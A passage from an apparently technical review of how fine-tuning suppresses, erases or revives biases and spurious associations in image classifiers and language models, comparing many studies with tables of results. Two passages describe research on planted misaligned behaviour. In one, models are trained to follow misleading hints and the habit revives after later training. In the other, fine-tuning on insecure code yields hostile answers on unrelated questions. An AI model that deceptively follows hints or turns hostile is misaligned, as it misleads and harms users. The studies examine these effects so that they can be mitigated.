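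Suppression and erasure depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way moves a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps of Adam, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. Random fluctuations in the gradient partly cancel and move the weight by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so the number of steps is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppression scales as $1/\eta$ and the time to lose the representations scales as $1/\eta^2$. Tripling the learning rate would therefore make suppression three times as fast and erasure nine times as fast. When the researchers removed the steady part of the gradient after suppression, the representations decayed on the same schedule, which also suggests that noise causes the decay.

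They saw a similar sequence in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French long before its representations of French began to degrade, at around step 100. It recovered at once if they added French back before the degradation began, but relearned French much less easily if they added it back later.

On this account, the new data determines how quickly the behaviour changes, while erasure results from long training. But the fine-tuning data omitted the old rules without contradicting them. Composition may matter more when a spurious feature is present and its correlation is weak. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that when the correlation was high, the part of a network devoted to a spurious feature stayed strong through long training, but when the correlation strength was about 0.6, that part shrank as the network learned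 the core feature.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow misleading hints on multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned them on counterexamples, and measured how well the correction survived further training. Before the correction, GPT-OSS-20B switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it answered correctly without a hint. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that paired a wrong hint with the right answer cut this rate to 5.9%. The rate rose to 7.5% after further training on 500 examples of following the hint, and to 35.5% after 2,000. Training instead on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and coding problems raised it from 5.9% to 11.1%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same unrelated problems raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

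The habit seems to have been revived rather than learned again, because the 2,000 examples amounted to about 16 updates, whereas the researchers had used nearly 190 smaller ones to create it. However, GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1% of the hints before any of this training, so the return to 35.5% isn't all due to the planted habit. Reinforcement learning that made the model recover from half-written bad answers held up better, with the model following 21.8% of the hints after the same 2,000 examples.

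Fine-tuning on unrelated data can revive what a model seems to have forgotten. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other training examples raised it to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a control model trained from scratch without the forgotten examples. The classifiers must therefore have kept some information about the forgotten examples.

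A correction can also outlast further training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) took weight changes that reduced stereotypes in base versions of Llama and Mistral and added them to the instruction-tuned versions, where they still worked. Instruction tuning had evidently left the relevant features mostly unchanged. The paper infers that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify these features, which is too strong a conclusion because nothing suggests that the instruction data was balanced to counter stereotypes.

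### When suppression is enough

A feature that stays in the representations isn't necessarily a fault. The bilingual model no longer wrote French, but for a time it could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. A network that describes photographs may need to recognise gender to choose a pronoun, even if gender should not affect the job title it gives.

A classifier may even need the gender feature to treat groups equally. Suppose lighting and styling make women's hair look lighter in photographs, so that the network measures $c + 0.3s$ instead of the true hair colour $c$. A classifier that uses only this measurement scores women 0.6 higher than men with the same hair. It can correct the error by subtracting $0.3s$ if it still has the gender feature.

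Last-layer retraining suppresses the association by design. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that the spurious attribute may remain as easy to decode as before. Retraining may change only how much that attribute contributes to the answer. This was enough for Kirichenko and colleagues to achieve large gains in worst-group accuracy. Orgad and colleagues got their lowest correlation for occupations, 0.15, by training a linear classifier on subsampled biographies without changing RoBERTa itself.

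Suppressing the association is enough for a classifier whose weights will stay fixed, if the developer has tested it on the kinds of input it will receive. It is riskier in a model that other people will use as a starting point. They may replace the last layer, which could be the only part that holds the correction, and train the new one on skewed data. Before releasing such a model, a developer could test it by retraining it in this way and doing the same to a control model that never had the bias.

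Even after full erasure, training long enough on skewed data brings the bias back when the core feature is noisy. Erasure only delays this, so anyone who keeps training the model still needs counterexamples in the later data.

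## Do large language models and vision-language models behave the same way?

Wang and Russakovsky removed most of an image classifier's bias by changing a modest share of its fine-tuning data. A year earlier, Steed and colleagues had little success with similar changes to the fine-tuning data of RoBERTa, a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, classifying online biographies into 28 occupations and detecting toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

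They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. To measure RoBERTa's association between women and nursing, they compared the probabilities it gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". To measure the finished classifier's bias, they divided its true positive rate (TPR) for women in each occupation by its TPR for men. The TPR is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognised as belonging to it. They had deleted the pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other words. For the comments, they measured how negative RoBERTa's completions of phrases about gay people, Muslims and other groups were, and then how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned those groups.

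Next they altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning by replacing its weights with random ones, adding noise to its word representations, or applying SentDebias, which estimates a bias direction in those representations and subtracts it. None of these changes affected the occupation classifier's bias much. Across occupations, the bias of a classifier trained from random weights correlated at 0.93 with that of the classifier fine-tuned from unaltered RoBERTa. At every strength of SentDebias, the classifier recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones.

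To compare the influence of pretraining with that of the new data, they fitted a regression. For occupations it has the form

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{pretrained bias} + \beta_2 \times \text{share of women in the data} + \text{controls}$$

Across all the pretrained versions, a ten-point increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. Reducing the pretrained bias by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For the comments, the false positive rate rose by 6.3% when the toxic share of a group's mentions rose by ten points, and by 3.7% when RoBERTa's suggestions about the group were one standard deviation more negative.

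The coefficients for the unmodified RoBERTa show a difference between the two tasks.

| Task | Pretrained bias, ignoring the new data | Pretrained bias, controlling for the new data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.043 | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Toxic comments | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.650 |

For occupations, the small positive effect of pretrained bias disappears once the regression includes the fine-tuning data. For comments, the effect doesn't shrink at all, so the fine-tuning data can't be the reason that bias before and after fine-tuning correlate. The estimate is less certain than 315 observations would suggest, because they come from a few dozen group names, each measured with several phrases. With a different measure of pretrained bias and one observation per name, the coefficient was 0.29 with a standard error of 0.18.

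### Balanced and scrubbed text

After Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies by discarding some of them, the classifier's bias still correlated at 0.94 with its original bias, even though the fine-tuning data appears to matter so much. The gaps for DJs, models, nurses and surgeons also barely changed at any intermediate level of balancing. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because the full set has over 400,000 biographies, enough for about 20,000 updates per pass, though balancing would have reduced that number.

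Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies, and balancing the data more than halved their measure of bias. One difference is that their balanced biographies still contained pronouns. A pronoun is a single strong cue, and balancing can teach a classifier to ignore it. Without pronouns, gender shows only through many weaker cues, some of which also carry information about a person's work. If female surgeons describe their work differently from male surgeons, including equal numbers of each won't make the two groups equally easy to recognise as surgeons.

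Steed and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a model resistant to simple changes of this kind. The evidence is weak for occupations, because they list no run that trained a model from random weights on balanced data. The toxicity task includes that comparison. They removed either all the comments that mentioned a group or only the toxic ones, then correlated the classifier's resulting bias with its original bias.

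| Comments removed | Pretrained RoBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments that mention the group | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments that mention the group | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The second row is good evidence of an inherited bias, because RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic after fine-tuning on data that no longer mentioned gay people. But that data therefore also contained no counterexamples, so by the span argument fine-tuning had little chance to correct the association.

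The first row is harder to reconcile with the idea that pretrained biases are easy to overwrite. Removing the toxic mentions of the group left only harmless ones, all of them counterexamples, which fully reversed the correlation between the group and toxicity. Yet the pattern of bias hardly changed. Group names are rare in these comments, so there may have been too few harmless mentions to matter. The correlation used to compare biases also reflects their order and relative size, so it would stay high if they all shrank in proportion. Still, Steed and colleagues saw no apparent reduction in the pretrained model's bias.

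### Corrections made before the last round of training

Steed and colleagues found that correcting RoBERTa before fine-tuning had little effect. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that such corrections can carry over. The two results are compatible because the corrections were different. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which edits word representations directly. Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for changing its answer when a group name was deleted. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without the penalty.

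The table shows the final classifier's bias on template sentences. The score measures how far the false positive rate for sentences with a given group name is from the overall rate, summed over many group names. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Intermediate data → final data | No intermediate round | Intermediate round without the penalty | Intermediate round with the penalty | Penalty in the final round instead |
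|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → more of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The penalty accounted for most of the improvement when the final data came from the same source. When the final data came from a different source, most of the improvement came from the extra round of hate-speech training, with or without the penalty. In the second row, the penalty added a further 1.8, which is less than the variation of 3.3 between runs. Applying the penalty in the final round worked best in every case.

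An intermediate round of fine-tuning can also increase bias. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict occupations and then to identify the person a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without the occupation training, 10.5 with it, and 9.3 when they corrected for gender during that training.

Freezing the corrected layers to protect the correction had mixed results. It lowered the score from 12.2 to 7.8 for Stormfront followed by Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when the order was reversed and reduced accuracy on the main task. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and relies instead on simple, spurious cues.

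They also looked at why the correction lasts. In the corrected model, group names had little influence on the answer, and the gradient of that influence was also small, so the first updates of the final round barely changed it. Both stayed small throughout. The same mechanism that preserved the useful correction here can also preserve a bias.

### New data that leaves the old association alone

Text summarisation shows inherited associations clearly because the right answer is in the article. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced the subjects' names with names from other countries. In one, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still described a French athlete. BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the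 XSum news dataset, generated a summary saying he was born in Tokyo.

The table shows how often the summary gave the nationality suggested by the new name, grouped by the name's origin. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise frozen network. PEGASUS is another pretrained model. ROUGE-L measures how closely a model's summaries match reference summaries.

| Model and training | American | European | Asian | African | ROUGE-L |
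|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, full fine-tuning | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 36.4 |
| BART, adapters | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 35.1 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 32.6 |
| PEGASUS, full fine-tuning | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 38.3 |

To connect these errors to pretraining, Ladhak and colleagues had the original models complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of". BART named the right country for 71% of the Asian names but only 14% of the American ones. Across countries, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries. Fine-tuning BART on two other news datasets made the errors rarer, but their pattern across countries remained, with even higher correlations of 0.91 and 0.94.

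Full fine-tuning removed more of the bias than last-layer retraining in the yellow-square experiment, but it produced the most errors in the summarization experiment. A likely reason is that XSum is noisy, and models trained on it tend to add facts that aren't in the article. The more of BART is trained, the better it learns to add such facts, which come from pretraining. PEGASUS made fewer errors partly because it copied longer passages from the article.

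None of the three datasets was designed to contradict the link between names and nationalities, so the experiment doesn't show that the link would survive counterexamples. The link also isn't necessarily a stereotype. Ladhak and colleagues point out that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each tied closely to one country, so names from those languages are better evidence of nationality than, for example, Swahili names.

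Itzhak and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from their crossed experiment that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and instruction data makes only minor adjustments. They treated each model's 32 bias scores as the coordinates of a point and tested whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random. Pretraining clearly matters more here, but a score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily.

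The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. These two models have similar architectures, which makes it less likely that the original result came only from differences between OLMo and T5.

Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of one of the 32 biases, even though that bias was barely measurable before fine-tuning. The bias is a tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on it and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning on their usual instruction data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues exchanged the instruction data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed the bias. But neither instruction dataset was built to counter these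 biases, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a corrective dataset would do.

### Bias transfer in CLIP

For vision-language models, Ramos and colleagues found no such influence of pretraining. From 29 versions of CLIP, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They froze each one and a language model called Phi-3, and trained only a small network to connect the two. They checked 28 correlations, each for a different combination of bias measure, task and attribute (such as gender or skin tone), and most were weak. The direction of a gap could also change, so a version of CLIP that matched captions better to pictures of lighter-skinned people didn't reliably lead to a system that answered questions about them better.

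Part of the difficulty is that a model's measured bias varies with the pictures used to test it. Ramos and colleagues sorted one photo collection into groups of similar images and measured bias in each. The version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. A bias score from one collection may therefore predict little about a task that uses another.

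The design also can't detect a bias that all ten versions share. If every version associated women with kitchens equally strongly and passed this association on in full, the correlation across versions would still be zero. The later convergence of the ten systems doesn't rule out such a bias either, since they could converge on a biased representation. The study also doesn't show what effect a different composition of the later training data would have. Ramos and colleagues cite other 2025 work in which CLIP's biases did affect tasks that use CLIP without further training, as one would expect if the later training hides or replaces those biases.

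### Associations that fine-tuning creates

New data can also give a model an association it didn't have. Shuieh and colleagues planted such associations and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, trains it on answers marked as good or bad.

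When the good answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant word or date, supervised fine-tuning often reached 40% to 48% accuracy, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that the preference methods put too much weight on whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which here included the date. The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems. Every training set contained at least 10% spurious examples, so there is no baseline without them, and some of these differences may reflect how well each method suits the task.

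An association planted in fine-tuning data can spread far beyond the subject of that data. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance. About 70% of the posts leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. The model then gave more right-leaning answers about healthcare, immigration and gun control.

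Their proposed remedy, GRASP, changes the training procedure and leaves the data as it is. They assume that the political slant pushes the weights in the same direction in nearly every post, while the financial content pushes them in many directions, because one post is about mortgages and another about pensions. Over thousands of posts, the shared push adds up. They therefore fine-tune the model once, find the strongest single direction in each matrix of weight changes, and write it as $uv^\top$. They then discard that model and train again from the start, removing this direction from every gradient $g$:

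$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The term in angle brackets is how much of the gradient lies along the direction. The table shows the results. An AI judge scored the financial advice from 0 to 5.

| Model | Right-leaning answers on other topics | Quality of financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

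GRASP removed more than half of the drift, but the advice was still worse than before any fine-tuning, so the data was poor for its stated purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't try adding left-leaning posts, the obvious change to the composition. The neutral posts dilute the slant without contradicting it. GRASP also can't overwrite an inherited bias, because it is designed to preserve everything the model learned in pretraining.

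In another experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile. With GRASP, none were, and the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often (92.3% of the time, against 93.9%). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that in earlier work the harmful answers didn't appear when the same kind of code came with an educational purpose. The answers in the two datasets were alike, so the difference must come from the context. Developers describing a dataset's composition may need to count the situations in which answers appear as well as the answers.

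*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) addresses inherited and new associations together. It covers logic and causal reasoning problems, where the events in a question shouldn't affect the answer. A model trained on a lot of text about smoking and lung cancer may answer from that knowledge even when the question states different facts. The method uses another language model to replace each event with a placeholder, then assigns each placeholder a random capital letter, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "Q = 1". The model trains on the rewritten problems and receives new ones in the same form.

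The letters don't evoke alarms or cancer, so they don't trigger the pretrained association. Because they are random, they don't predict the answer in the new data either, which keeps that data balanced. With 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed both ordinarily fine-tuned models and larger models on two benchmarks. The old association presumably remains in the weights and could return if someone gave the model an unmodified question. Steed and colleagues removed group names only from the training data, whereas Gui and Ji remove events both during training and when the model is used. Removing events works when the answer depends only on the structure of the problem, but not when the model has to summarize a biography, because the summary must include what happened.

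### Counterexamples for generated text

A developer can count the photographs in each of the four groups of a hair-colour dataset, but generated text has no fixed set of labels. The altered biographies come close to proper counterexamples, because each pairs a name associated with one nationality with a different stated nationality. But 15 nationalities make 210 combinations of a misleading name and a true nationality, and nationality is only one fact about a person.

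A method can work on average and still fail for some combinations. *AdvSumm* (2025) used adversarial training to reduce the same name-based errors in BART. The errors fell markedly for names from Asian countries but rose slightly for a few pairs of countries, including Great Britain with Japan and Vietnam with the United States.

The right output is also less obvious. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) proposes several definitions of bias and distinguishes bias in the article from bias the summariser adds. If an article describes a male politician's policies and a female politician's clothes, a faithful summary will repeat the difference. A developer who wants a counterexample has to decide whether to change the article, the summary or both, and the answer depends on which definition of bias they use.

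A summary can avoid an error by leaving out a subject such as nationality, but training on that summary does little to contradict the association. Counting errors in such summaries can also make a model look less biased than it is. Automatic measures can be inaccurate too. *AdvSumm* describes a word-list measure of emotional framing that gave a generated headline a score of zero when its tone clearly called for a positive score.

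Coverage is even harder when the bias appears on subjects that the training data never mentions. To counter the political drift, a developer could add left-leaning posts about finance, which would remove the correlation where it arose, or balanced answers about healthcare and immigration, which would correct the drift where it does harm. Comparisons between answers, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues added for their reward models, don't require one correct text, but someone still has to choose which features to vary.

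### Which associations did the new data contradict?

The studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether pretraining or fine-tuning determines a large model's biases, in large part because they tested different things.

| Study | Association tested | Did the fine-tuning data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Both inherited and created | Partly: balanced biographies, and comments with only harmless mentions |
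| Jin and colleagues | Both, after an earlier correction | Not deliberately |
| Ladhak and colleagues | Inherited | No |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Both | No |
| Ramos and colleagues | Inherited | No |
| Shuieh and colleagues | Created | Not necessarily |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Created | No |
| Gui and Ji | Both | Random letters removed the correlation |

Small image networks also keep a bias that nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts, so an association that survives ordinary data is unsurprising. The results of Steed and colleagues are the real exception, and they come from a model with 125 million parameters.

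None of these studies provides a dose-response curve for an inherited bias in a large generative model. Steed and colleagues varied the degree of balancing in ten-point steps, but only for RoBERTa. Shuieh and colleagues tested much larger models, but at only two levels and with planted associations. A comparable experiment would take a generative model with a known bias, add increasing numbers of counterexamples, and repeat each step with a control model that lacks the bias.
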